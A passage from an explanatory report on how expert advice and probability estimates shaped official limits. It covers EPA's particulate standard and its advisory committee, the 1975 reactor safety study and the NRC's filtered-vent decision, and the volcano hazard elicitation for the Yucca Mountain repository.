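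EPA's staff scientists agreed more with the minority and the dismissed panel, according to another Mondaq commentary. Administrator Andrew Wheeler sided with the majority, and in December 2020 he kept the limit at 12.

### From 12 to 9

In 2021 the new Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the entire committee. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* called this unusual. Regan's seven appointees included two of the dismissed members. The new chair, Lianne Sheppard, had been on the panel that EPA disbanded in 2018.

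Cox sued over the new appointments, along with Stanley Young, a statistician whom Regan had removed from EPA's broader Science Advisory Board. They argued that the committees were not fairly balanced and left out industry's point of view. In February 2022, a federal judge refused to halt the committees' work while the case continued.

EPA meanwhile updated its scientific assessment with newer studies. In 2022 the new committee agreed unanimously that the annual limit for fine particulate matter, 12 micrograms per cubic meter, was too high. The majority recommended 8 to 10 and the minority 10 to 11. EPA Administrator Michael Regan chose 9, and EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) made that the standard.

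| Who advised EPA | Year | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic meter) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed panel, all 20 members | 2019 | 8 to 10 |
| Official committee, 4 members | 2019 | 12 |
| Official committee, 2 members | 2019 | below 12 |
| New official committee, majority | 2022 | 8 to 10 |
| New official committee, minority | 2022 | 10 to 11 |

### How much the members mattered

The two groups of 2019 come closest to a test of whether membership changes the advice, since they had much the same evidence at the same time. Their recommendations differed by 2 to 4 micrograms, up to a third of the existing limit. The official vote was 4–2, so replacing two members of the majority with people who shared the minority's view would have reversed the advice.

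But the dismissed panel was also larger and had more specialists in the health effects of particles, so its members could say that better knowledge explained the gap. Neither group was a random sample of qualified scientists. EPA had assembled the panel in 2015 under President Obama, and President Trump's appointees had chosen Cox and his colleagues.

The change between 2019 and 2022 is harder to interpret because both the members and the evidence had changed. Two members served on both committees, which allows a limited comparison. One of them supported keeping the limit at 12 in 2019 but concluded from the newer evidence that it was inadequate, according to *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruling that later upheld the limit of 9. Turnover on the committee can't explain that member's change of position. But this is only one member, and Regan had decided which of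 the dismissed members to bring back.

Much of the difference between the limits of 12 and 9 comes from how each Administrator summarized the studies. Each study reports the average concentration its participants breathed. Wheeler gave weight to the mean of those averages, 13.5, and saw no need to lower the existing limit, which was already below it. Regan started from the lowest average in a key US study, 9.3, and set the limit slightly below it.

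The new study, which reported 9.3, would have made little difference under Wheeler's method. If his 13.5 had been the mean of ten studies, an eleventh at 9.3 would have lowered it only to 13.1, still above 12. The dismissed panel had also reached 8 to 10 before EPA added the newer studies. The new evidence therefore strengthened the case for a lower limit, but the choice of method probably affected the number more.

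The choice of 9 also included a margin. EPA said in its rule that a limit 15 to 18 percent above the average in a study would generally keep people's exposures below the levels with the best evidence of harm. For a study average of 9.3, that gives a limit of 10.7 to 11.0, and industry groups argued that EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10. Regan went lower to protect people living in the most polluted part of an area, where concentrations exceed the average. How much protection the most exposed people should get is a judgment that more epidemiology would not settle.

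Membership alone does not seem to decide the number, because the Administrator sets it. The Administrator usually appoints the members too, so a cautious committee and a strict limit may both reflect the same election. The members control the range of numbers that an Administrator can adopt without a difficult explanation. Wheeler could cite four scientists in support of 12, while Regan could cite a committee unanimously opposed to it, which the D.C. Circuit counted among his good reasons for changing course.

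No court ruled on Wheeler's decision. Opponents sued, but the case was on hold for more than five years while EPA reconsidered. The judges who upheld the limit of 9 also said the evidence might have supported other conclusions, and they defer heavily to EPA on science, so a limit of 12 backed by a committee majority might have been upheld too.

### The committee since 2025

On January 28, 2025, a week after President Trump returned to office, EPA emailed members of CASAC and the Science Advisory Board that it was "resetting" both groups (Michigan Public, 2025). EPA said it wanted to reverse the politicization of the committees under President Biden. CASAC then had no members for more than thirteen months.

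During that time EPA tried to remove the limit of 9 without a new scientific review. It first told the D.C. Circuit that it planned to write a replacement rule, but in November 2025 it asked the judges to strike the limit down instead (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). Unlike a new rule, a court order would not have required public comment or a reasoned explanation for rejecting the committee's unanimous 2022 advice.

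EPA now sided with the industry groups and states that had sued. It argued that it should have reviewed all the science thoroughly before changing the limit outside the five-year cycle, and that it should have considered cost. The court unanimously rejected both arguments in June 2026. It held that Congress had required a thorough review every five years but had left EPA free to act sooner on the most relevant studies. The judges also noted that the states had accused Regan of pursuing environmental justice and climate goals but had not accused the committee of improper motives.

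By then EPA had dismissed everyone who had given the 2022 advice, but the advice was still in the record, because replacing a committee affects later recommendations much more than earlier ones. The limit still faces delay and another appeal. In July a court found that EPA had missed its deadline for identifying the areas that exceed the limit, and gave it until early 2027 (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). In August business groups, supported by 25 states, asked the Supreme Court to take the case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*). They repeated the arguments about thorough review and cost, and warned that one change to a limit could "impose enormous regulatory costs" (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

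EPA appointed a new CASAC in March 2026, with Cox again as chair. It included industry representatives but no academic researchers, who usually hold most of the seats, although many had been nominated (Reilly and Guillén, 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*). By contrast, the 37 members of the new Science Advisory Board included 21 academics and five industry representatives (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board*). This difference fits the idea that pressure concentrates where advice has the most legal weight, since the Clean Air Act requires EPA to explain departures from CASAC's recommendations in particular. That legal weight may explain why administrations fight over the committee, but Congress gave it this role in 1977, and mass dismissals of its members began only in 2021. Growing hostility between the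 parties over environmental rules is a likelier reason for the timing.

### Industry pay and agency grants

Each side in these disputes thinks the other side's funding is the problem. Pruitt argued in 2017 that a scientist who depends on EPA for research funding cannot judge the agency's work independently. He said members of three EPA advisory bodies had received $77 million in agency grants over three years. A grant holder might hesitate to contradict the agency or favor findings that make the research look important enough to fund again. The second worry resembles Crippa and Bayer's suspicion about career incentives among IPCC authors.

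Scientists who opposed the ban replied that EPA awards grants through competitive review and doesn't dictate the results. Grant recipients are often the leading researchers on the subject, so excluding them deprives a committee of expertise. Pruitt's policy was also uneven, exempting state, tribal and local agencies that received EPA grants and putting no new limit on scientists with industry funding. In April 2020 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the policy because EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that a grant did not by itself disqualify an adviser. EPA gave up the policy that summer, after the committee had already advised keeping the limit at 12.

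Industry pay usually gives an adviser a more direct stake than a grant does. A stricter limit can cost an employer money, so an adviser who favors one may be working against the company that pays him. A grant holder will not normally gain or lose a grant because the limit is 9 rather than 12. The 2019 panel is evidence against Pruitt's first concern, since academics of the kind who depend most on EPA grants publicly contradicted the agency's leadership. It is weaker evidence against the second, because they recommended what a researcher who wanted more attention to particles would also recommend.

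The same test raises a problem for defenders of the tobacco committee. An expert whom lawyers pay to testify about the harm of cigarettes benefits if an official report agrees with him, whether or not the report is right. Samet and his colleagues may well have formed their views from the evidence long before anyone paid them, and lawyers tend to hire experts who already agree with them. But a scientist who consults for an oil company could offer the same defense. A rule that bars payments from only one side, as Congress's rule for the tobacco committee did, must rest on a judgment that the other side's money distorts less.

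Rules about money also don't guarantee expertise. The Clean Air Act reserves one seat on CASAC for a physician. Pulmonologists, cardiologists and others who had studied air pollution's effects on health held the seat for 50 years. In 2026 EPA gave it to Brian Joondeph, an eye surgeon and political commentator (Joselow 2026). Past committee members criticized the choice, but the law requires only that the member be a physician.

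## Reactor accident probabilities and the cost of safety equipment

The US government's first estimate of how often a nuclear reactor would melt down, made in 1975, is the closest precedent for an official probability of catastrophe. No large commercial reactor had melted down by then, so the government had no accidents to count, whereas epidemiologists can count deaths from air pollution every year. Regulators later used similar estimates to decide whether safety equipment was worth its cost, notably after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

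### Why the government wanted a probability

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, spent the 1960s trying to overcome the embarrassment caused by one of its own reports. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress had asked for the figures while preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Nobody could calculate the probability of such an accident, so the AEC relied on a poll of experts and called the probability "exceedingly low". According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), some experts refused to give a number because that would suggest a meaningful one existed. A 1965 update, which the AEC did not publish, put the worst case at perhaps 45,000 deaths,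 mainly because reactors had become larger.

The AEC had hoped that a low probability would put those deaths in perspective. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two methods it used to estimate one. The first used the little operating data available and showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. The second mixed data with judgment and gave a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. General Electric, which made reactors, put the odds of a routine disturbance in which the emergency shutdown also failed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this "nonsense", and AEC staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. A single defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

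By 1972 several decisions depended on a better estimate of the probability of a severe reactor accident. In August the AEC's chairman told Congress that a new study would inform recommendations on whether to extend or change the Price-Anderson Act. A low probability would make the government's share of the liability look cheap, although critics could reply that such a safe industry didn't need the Act's protection. The AEC also left the worst accidents out of the environmental impact statements for individual plants because it considered them too unlikely, and the EPA was pressing it to show why.

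The AEC paid for the study, which cost about $4 million, and housed most of the work at its own headquarters. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as part-time director to give the project some independence. Saul Levine, an AEC employee, ran it day to day. Congress abolished the AEC before the study was complete, and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final report in October 1975.

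### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team could not count meltdowns, so it found out how often pumps, valves and operators failed and combined those rates using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could then work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

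As an invented example, suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling then fails if both of its pumps fail or if it loses power. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts and the power once in 10,000. The fault tree multiplies the chances of failures that must happen together and, for rare failures, adds those that are alternatives:

both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

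emergency cooling fails: 1 in 10,000 + 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 5,000

The event tree supplies the last step:

meltdown: 1/1,000 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 5 million per year

If the building around the reactor then failed to contain the radioactivity one time in ten, the chance of a large release would be 1 in 50 million.

The multiplication for the pumps assumes that they fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance error that disables both. The two pumps would then fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, and a meltdown would be about six times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Fires, floods and earthquakes can also damage several systems at once, so multiple backups may add less safety than they would if they failed independently.

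The trees also include only accidents that someone has thought of. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of possible sequences at two plants and thought it had probably not missed an important one, but conceded that it could not prove this.

### One in 20,000, and the meteorites

The team added up all the sequences and estimated a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year that the core would melt. For the 100 reactors that the AEC expected the country to have by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The team thought that a typical meltdown would kill nobody outside the plant, because deaths would also require a large release from the containment building and unfavorable weather and wind direction.

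Most readers saw only the executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). The summary gave a 1 in a million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people, and compared this to the equal chance of a meteorite striking a US population center and killing 1,000 people.

The comparison counted only people who would die within about a year of the accident. A table elsewhere in the summary shows that an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 additional cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, or about 5,000 in thirty years. With 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000. By the study's figures, an accident that harmed thousands of people was therefore about 100 times as likely as the meteorite.

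The summary gave accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction, which puts the meltdown figure between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. In its press release, the NRC called the report "soundly based and impressive" and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

### What the sponsor influenced

Tom Murley, who worked on the study for the AEC, kept a notebook of its internal meetings in 1972 and 1973. Wellock, the NRC's historian, used it to reconstruct what the agency's leaders wanted. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740", the 1957 Brookhaven report. Commissioner James Ramey did not want Rasmussen to estimate the consequences of accidents until he had convincing probabilities, and the commission initially agreed to limit that part. Ramey joked, "If it shows just one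 human life [lost], I'm against it." Ramey also added a section comparing nuclear power with everyday risks such as cars and airplanes, which became the executive summary.

Ramey gave way in May 1973, when Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of 1 in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree analysis by then. That September he told Congress he expected his results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

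The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 17,000, which according to Wellock surprised even Rasmussen. His two estimates are not quite comparable, because most meltdowns in the draft would have had no serious health effects. In the final report, an accident that killed at least ten people within a year had a chance of 1 in 3 million per reactor, which supported the AEC's optimism about deaths soon after an accident. But the team's published figure for meltdowns was about 50 times higher than the one in a million that many nuclear experts had assumed. The summary reflects the sponsor's wishes more clearly than the meltdown estimate does.

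Critics thought the influence went further. The Union of Concerned Scientists obtained internal AEC documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *"Rasmussen Report" Is Demolished By Union of Concerned Scientists*, an article from a fellow campaign group, Friends of the Earth, asserted that the documents "plainly reveal" a study skewed toward a predetermined conclusion. The most damaging were memos by a team member named Gilbert about quality assurance, the checks that builders and operators follow approved designs and procedures. Under "Approach A", the team would collect only evidence that the checks worked. Gilbert instead recommended "Approach B", under which the team would consider the defects that inspectors had found.

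The NRC later asked outside experts to review the whole study, including this episode. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the charge of dishonesty to be "without merit" because the study team had rejected Approach A, but wrote that even considering that approach deserved "strong disapprobation". One panel member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from this part of the review.

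The final report omitted a long section on quality assurance, which the study team said was not relevant to the task. Gilbert gave the panel a different explanation. He said the facts in the section were indisputable but that opponents of nuclear power could have misused them, and he thought Rasmussen and Levine had been right to omit the section. His account suggests that at least one member of the team considered how the public would react when judging what evidence the report should contain, though it does not show that anyone altered a probability.

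### What the Lewis review found

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that held hearings on the study in 1977, asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC set up a technical review instead. The seven reviewers included past critics and defenders of the study. Their chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis, wrote that the commissioners had "never tried to influence us in any way". One reviewer, Robert Budnitz, took a senior research job at the NRC in August 1978, a month before the review came out. The review was still severe, so the appointment doesn't seem to have softened it.

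Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the meltdown probability in the study they reviewed was too high or too low, but they were certain that its range of uncertainty was too narrow. The study had underestimated operators' ability to improvise their way out of trouble, which would make the estimate too high, but it had also dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, which would make the estimate too low.

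The treatment of emergency shutdown shows how the range came to look narrower than it was. The team's upper and lower bounds for the chance that a common cause would disable the system differed by a factor of a million. The team took their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the bounds were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, for example, the geometric mean would be 1 in a million. Any expert who supplies an absurdly low bound can pull the result down a long way, even though the method looks neutral. Lewis and colleagues called the practice "most deplorable" because the lower bound had nothing to do with the real chance of failure.

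The reviewers also found that the team had responded badly to criticism. In the AEC's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), the agency's own regulatory staff had expressed reservations about the method. One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and thought that 34 remained in the final report. Many readers had suggested labeling the deaths in the summary's graphs "early fatalities", but the team did not. Asked about contaminated groundwater, the team wrote that radioactive strontium in a small river would stay well below the permitted level. The reviewers repeated the calculation with the team's own numbers and got ten times the permitted level.

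Even so, they considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to rank accidents by importance. A ranking can be correct even when the absolute probabilities are wrong. If every accident sequence were five times as likely as the team thought, for example, the order would stay the same.

Operating experience could not establish the absolute probability of a meltdown. Large US reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without one, which by a standard statistical rule excluded, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 1 in 100 per reactor. The 1975 estimate was 200 times lower than that limit, and only the event and fault trees supported the lower figure. In a footnote, von Hippel doubted that this method could ever give high confidence that the true chance was far below the limit set by experience.

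### Ten weeks in 1979

On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but to keep using the method where the data were good enough. The headlines omitted the instruction to keep using the method, and the *Washington Post* reported that the NRC had called the study unreliable.

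On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A pump failed and a relief valve stuck open. Instruments indicated that the valve had closed, and the operators let cooling water escape for hours. Very little radiation reached the public. Regulators had long concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned the NRC that its research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

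The accident restored much of the study's reputation. It supported the study's ranking of accidents, which few people had disputed, but the public argument had been about the total probability and the comparison with meteorites. Lewis and colleagues thought that the executive summary had diverted attention from more serious questions of reactor safety, so the sponsor's attempt at reassurance may have harmed safety as well as credibility. The NRC expanded its use of the method after the accident. Bartel records Budnitz saying in 2015 that the study's frequencies had turned out "more or less right".

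### Paying for a filter

Probabilities from event and fault trees later became an input to cost-benefit analysis. Under its backfit rule, the NRC can order the owner of an existing plant to install any equipment the agency considers necessary for adequate protection of the public, regardless of cost. To require anything more, the agency generally has to show that the equipment would make the plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost.

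The accident at Fukushima tested the rule. The damaged reactors had small containment buildings of a General Electric design called Mark I. When a core overheats in such a building, operators may have to vent steam and gas to stop the pressure from bursting it. The operators at Fukushima had trouble opening the vents, and hydrogen explosions followed. The United States had 23 Mark I reactors and 8 of the similar Mark II type. In March 2012 the NRC ordered more reliable vents at all 31. Its staff then considered whether the vents should also work after the core had begun to melt, and whether they should have filters to trap radioactive material.

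The staff multiplied the chance of core damage by the harm a vent would avert, and compared the result with the vent's cost. The averted harm included radiation doses, which the NRC's guidance valued at $2,000 per person-rem. One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a hundredth of a rem to each of a hundred people. The table, from slides by NRC staff, gives the results for one plant.

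| | Vent without a filter | Vent with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Benefit if the yearly chance of core damage is 1 in 50,000 | $0.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Benefit if it is 1 in 5,000 | $9.4 million | $16.5 million |
| Net result at 1 in 50,000 | –$1.1 million | –$14.5 million |
| Net result at 1 in 5,000 | +$7.4 million | +$0.4 million |

The benefits cover the remaining life of a plant. For a plant with 20 years left, a yearly accident chance of 1 in 50,000 adds up to 1 in 2,500. Without discounting, a benefit of $1.6 million implies that the filtered vent would avert about $4 billion of harm in an accident.

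The break-even probability, at which the expected benefits equal the cost, is about 1 in 5,100 a year for the filtered vent compared with doing nothing. An analyst who thought accidents ten times as likely as the staff's lower figure could barely justify it. But a plant could have a vent without a filter for $2 million. Adding the filter cost another $14.1 million and brought only $0.7 million of extra benefit at the lower probability, or $7.1 million at the higher one. The break-even probability for the filter alone is about 1 in 2,500 a year, about 20 times the staff's lower figure.

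Changing other assumptions would not easily have justified the filter. Even if the NRC had tripled the dollar value of a person-rem, and the whole benefit came from avoided radiation, the filter would have produced about $2 million in benefits at a cost of $14 million under the lower accident probability.

### The staff, the industry and the vote

The staff recommended the filters anyway, in November 2012. The backfit analysis allowed for considerations that are hard to express in money, and an NRC staff evaluation describes weighing them alongside the figures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes the staff's conclusion that filtered vents offered "the most regulatory certainty and the timeliest implementation". Most severe accidents at these reactors would require venting, and a filter would reduce the resulting release. Many European reactors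 had had filters for years, and the staff proposed an order that would have required them at these reactors by the end of 2017.

At the NRC's public briefing in January 2013, an industry speaker agreed that plants should limit the contamination of land but argued for a "performance-based approach". Each plant could choose how to keep radioactive material in, for instance by spraying water inside the containment building, instead of having to buy a filter. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, then wrote to the NRC's chairman. According to an NRC staff memo, the commissioners told the staff to study the letter and an analysis by the reactors' owners, but also to explain why the flexible approach would cover fewer kinds of accident than filters would. The dispute was partly about money. The staff estimated that filtered vents at all 31 reactors would have cost about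 $500 million, and Power Magazine reported other estimates of $30 million for the equipment at a single plant.

In March 2013 the commissioners voted 4–1 against ordering filters. *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigned for the filters, lists the votes. The chairman, Allison Macfarlane, sided with the staff. William Ostendorff, William Magwood and George Apostolakis preferred to consider filtering through a slower rulemaking, and Kristine Svinicki opposed the order. Apostolakis was a leading academic specialist in the kind of probability analysis that Rasmussen had pioneered. Dalton (2013), in *NRC To Improve Post-Fukushima Venting Requirements For BWRs*, reports that the commission did order all 31 reactors to have vents that would work in a severe accident. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert reported that the staff later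 called the rulemaking on filters "not necessary". In 2015 the commissioners ended it without requiring filters.

The industry lobbied and got most of what it wanted, but the votes are weak evidence that the lobbying mattered, because the commissioners chose the option that the calculation favored at both of the probabilities the staff had used. Campaigners saw the NRC as giving in to the companies it regulates. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013) carried a statement that the NRC had given up its "regulatory integrity" for the industry's gain.

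In the disputes over ethylene oxide and formaldehyde, companies attacked an official number that supported expensive controls. Here the official number already favored the companies, so they had little reason to contest it, while the NRC's own staff and the campaigners wanted to look beyond it. This fits the view that parties contest a number because of the decision it leads to. An uncontested number is therefore not necessarily accurate, since the side with the most money may be content with it.

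### Comparing the prediction with the record

The United States has accumulated roughly 4,500 reactor-years of commercial operation and has had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If the 1975 estimate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years were exactly right, the chance of at least one by now would have been about 20 percent, so the accident doesn't refute the estimate. It does count heavily against the older belief that the chance was one in a million per reactor-year, which would have made the chance of at least one meltdown about 1 in 220.

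A single accident reveals little about the true accident rate. One meltdown in 4,500 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with any rate between about one per 800 reactor-years and one per 180,000. Half a century of experience would therefore do little to reveal whether an estimate was several times too high or too low.

The worldwide record is larger but harder to interpret. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect one. If the five count separately, the chance of five or more is less than half a percent, which suggests that the estimate is too low for the world's reactors. But the same tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. If they count as one accident, the total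 is three, and the chance of three or more is about 8 percent. Some analysts would also leave out Chernobyl, because its Soviet design was unlike anything in the study. Others would add partial meltdowns at small early reactors. Rasmussen's team had studied only two American plants, and warned against applying its figure to the reactors of later decades.

The figures the NRC uses today are even harder to check. US plants have run for about 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By the same statistical rule as before, this record rules out only a meltdown chance above about 1 in 1,300 per reactor each year, whereas the staff's lower figure in the vent analysis was 1 in 50,000. In a later risk study, the NRC advised caution about any estimate below 1 in 100,000, because analysts may not have thought of every kind of failure. The uncertainty had less effect on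 the case for filters than it might have, because even at the worldwide rate of five meltdowns in 20,000 reactor-years, the filter itself would have provided about $9 million in benefits at a cost of $14 million.

### Changes to the regulator since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. Two of the order's instructions concern quantities used alongside accident probabilities, though it does not set any of the probabilities.

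The NRC has to reconsider the assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. The dollar value of a safety device depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a filter would spare a million people half a rem each. At $2,000 per person-rem, the averted dose is worth $1 billion. If the NRC decided that doses below one rem were harmless, the averted dose would be worth nothing, although keeping farms and towns uncontaminated would still count as a benefit. Similarly, under EPA's proposed threshold for formaldehyde, reducing exposures already below the threshold would not count as preventing cancers.

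The order also directs the NRC to concentrate its safety assessments on credible and realistic risks. This could save effort on far-fetched scenarios, but someone has to decide which accidents are credible. An accident judged not credible adds nothing to the expected benefit of a safety device, however many people it might kill. The AEC used the same reasoning around 1970 to keep the worst accidents out of its impact statements.

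NRC commissioners have also become easier to replace. The five commissioners serve fixed terms, and by law no more than three can belong to one party. In 2013, a president who disliked the vote on filters would have had to wait for a vacancy to replace a commissioner. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended. An earlier order had placed the rules of independent agencies, including the NRC, under White House review.

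## The volcano probability for the Yucca Mountain waste site

Reactor regulation relies on someone's judgment of which accidents are credible enough to consider, but the rules for Yucca Mountain, Nevada, set a numerical cutoff. The US government planned to bury spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste there. The Department of Energy (DOE) would build the underground repository, the NRC would license it, and EPA sets the radiation limits. To get a license, DOE has to predict the dose that people living nearby would receive. A section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments?*, requires DOE to leave out any event with less than 1 chance in 100 million per year of occurring.

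An earlier NRC version of the rule, *Limits on performance assessments*, put the cutoff at 1 chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which comes to the same thing:

1 in 10,000 ÷ 10,000 years = 1 in 100 million per year

The two wordings give different cutoffs over periods longer than 10,000 years. In 2004, after Nevada and others sued, the D.C. Circuit rejected the plan to apply the radiation limits for only 10,000 years. EPA then extended them to a million years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009). A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 over a million years would have meant 1 in 10 billion per year, which would have required DOE to consider much rarer disasters than the yearly cutoff did.

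The estimated probability of volcanic activity at the site was close to the regulatory threshold. The Lathrop Wells volcano erupted about 20 kilometers south of the site 80,000 years ago, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain*, and a few others have erupted nearby over the past 10 million years. The main danger is that a dike, a sheet of magma that rises through a crack, could cut through the tunnels. Because there were so few eruptions to count, the probability depended heavily on judgment. DOE therefore commissioned an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them.

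### Choosing and questioning the experts

Earlier studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants had shown that the way experts were consulted could change the estimate. One study put its experts in teams that had to agree on their estimates, while another questioned experts separately, held no workshops and did not record their reasons. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes a compromise in which the experts debated as a group but gave their estimates individually. The Yucca Mountain study took about 18 months.

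The organizers, led by the consulting firm Geomatrix, asked 22 earth scientists for nominations and ended up with more than 70 names. They wanted a mix of specialties and employers, and some people who had never worked in the area. They invited 17 candidates. Ten accepted, four declined because of their schedules, and three declined because of possible conflicts of interest. Most of the ten were academics, but the group also included two geologists from the US Geological Survey and Bruce Crowe of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who had led research on the site's volcanoes for DOE.

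At the first of four workshops, the experts listed the data they needed. At the second, researchers explained competing ways to predict where and when volcanoes would erupt. The third included training in how to state probabilities, with exercises that showed how easily people understate their uncertainty. The panel also went on two field trips, the second at its own request.

Interviewers then questioned each expert for two days in San Francisco and took the notes, so that he could concentrate on explaining his reasoning. At the fourth workshop, the experts presented their estimates and challenged one another's. They also saw preliminary results and learned which assumptions affected those results most. Each expert could then revise his estimates, and his written account of them went through several drafts before he approved it.

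### From maps to a probability

Most of the judgments concerned where future eruptions might occur, how often, and how long the dikes would be. The organizers divided the region into squares one kilometer on a side and calculated:

yearly chance of a hit = sum over all squares of (eruption rate × chance that a dike from that square reaches the repository)

An expert did not have to choose a single map or rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that he gives 60 percent weight to a map that confines most eruptions to Crater Flat, the valley west of the mountain, and 40 percent to one that allows just as many at the mountain itself. The first map gives a chance of 2 in a billion per year and the second 30 in a billion. His mean is then:

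0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2 in a billion

His mean is above the cutoff of 10 in a billion, even though the map he favors gives a probability far below it.

The results chapter of the same *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives a mean for each expert.

| Expert | Mean chance of a hit per year, in billionths |
|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 |
| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 |
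| George Walker | 5.8 |
| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 |
| *Regulatory cutoff* | *10* |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 |
| Richard Carlson | 14 |
| Richard Fisher | 18 |
| Michael Sheridan | 18 |
| William Hackett | 30 |
| George Thompson | 33 |
| **All ten, weighted equally** | **15** |

The highest estimate is about 20 times the lowest, and four of the ten are below the cutoff. Even so, disagreement between the experts accounted for only about a third of the total uncertainty. The rest was the experts' uncertainty about their own estimates. The largest source of it, at about 40 percent, was the difficulty of estimating an eruption rate from so few volcanoes, and a larger panel would not have reduced that difficulty much.

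Combining estimates with equal weights means taking their arithmetic mean, which high values pull upward. Thompson's and Hackett's estimates together make up 43 percent of the total. The median of the ten means is 12.5 in a billion. Their geometric mean, which Rasmussen's team had used for reactor shutdown failures, is 10.7 in a billion. All three figures are above the cutoff, but the geometric mean would fall below it, to 9.4, without Thompson's estimate. The arithmetic mean would stay just above 10 even without the two highest estimates.

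Some elicitations give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Guidance available at the time also let organizers reduce the weight of an expert who refused to consider rival views. The Yucca Mountain organizers tried to make such adjustments unnecessary by choosing the experts carefully and giving them all the same data. The panel agreed that equal weights were most appropriate.

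To test how much the choice of experts mattered, the organizers simulated 1,000 panels by drawing ten names at random from the actual members, allowing repeats. They concluded that they would not expect a new panel to produce a significantly different result. That is fair for the size of the estimate, but less so for which side of the cutoff it falls on. A rough calculation from the ten members' means suggests that about 7 percent of such panels would have fallen below the cutoff of 10 in a billion.

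### What DOE had to do next

The combined mean is about one and a half times the cutoff. Over 10,000 years it comes to:

1.5 in 100 million × 10,000 = 1.5 in 10,000

The panel's combined estimate was above the cutoff of 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, so DOE could not leave volcanoes out of its safety case. But the cutoff is equivalent to about 10 in a billion per year, and the 90 percent range for the estimate ran from 0.54 to 49 in a billion per year, so the panel was far from certain that the true chance was above the cutoff.

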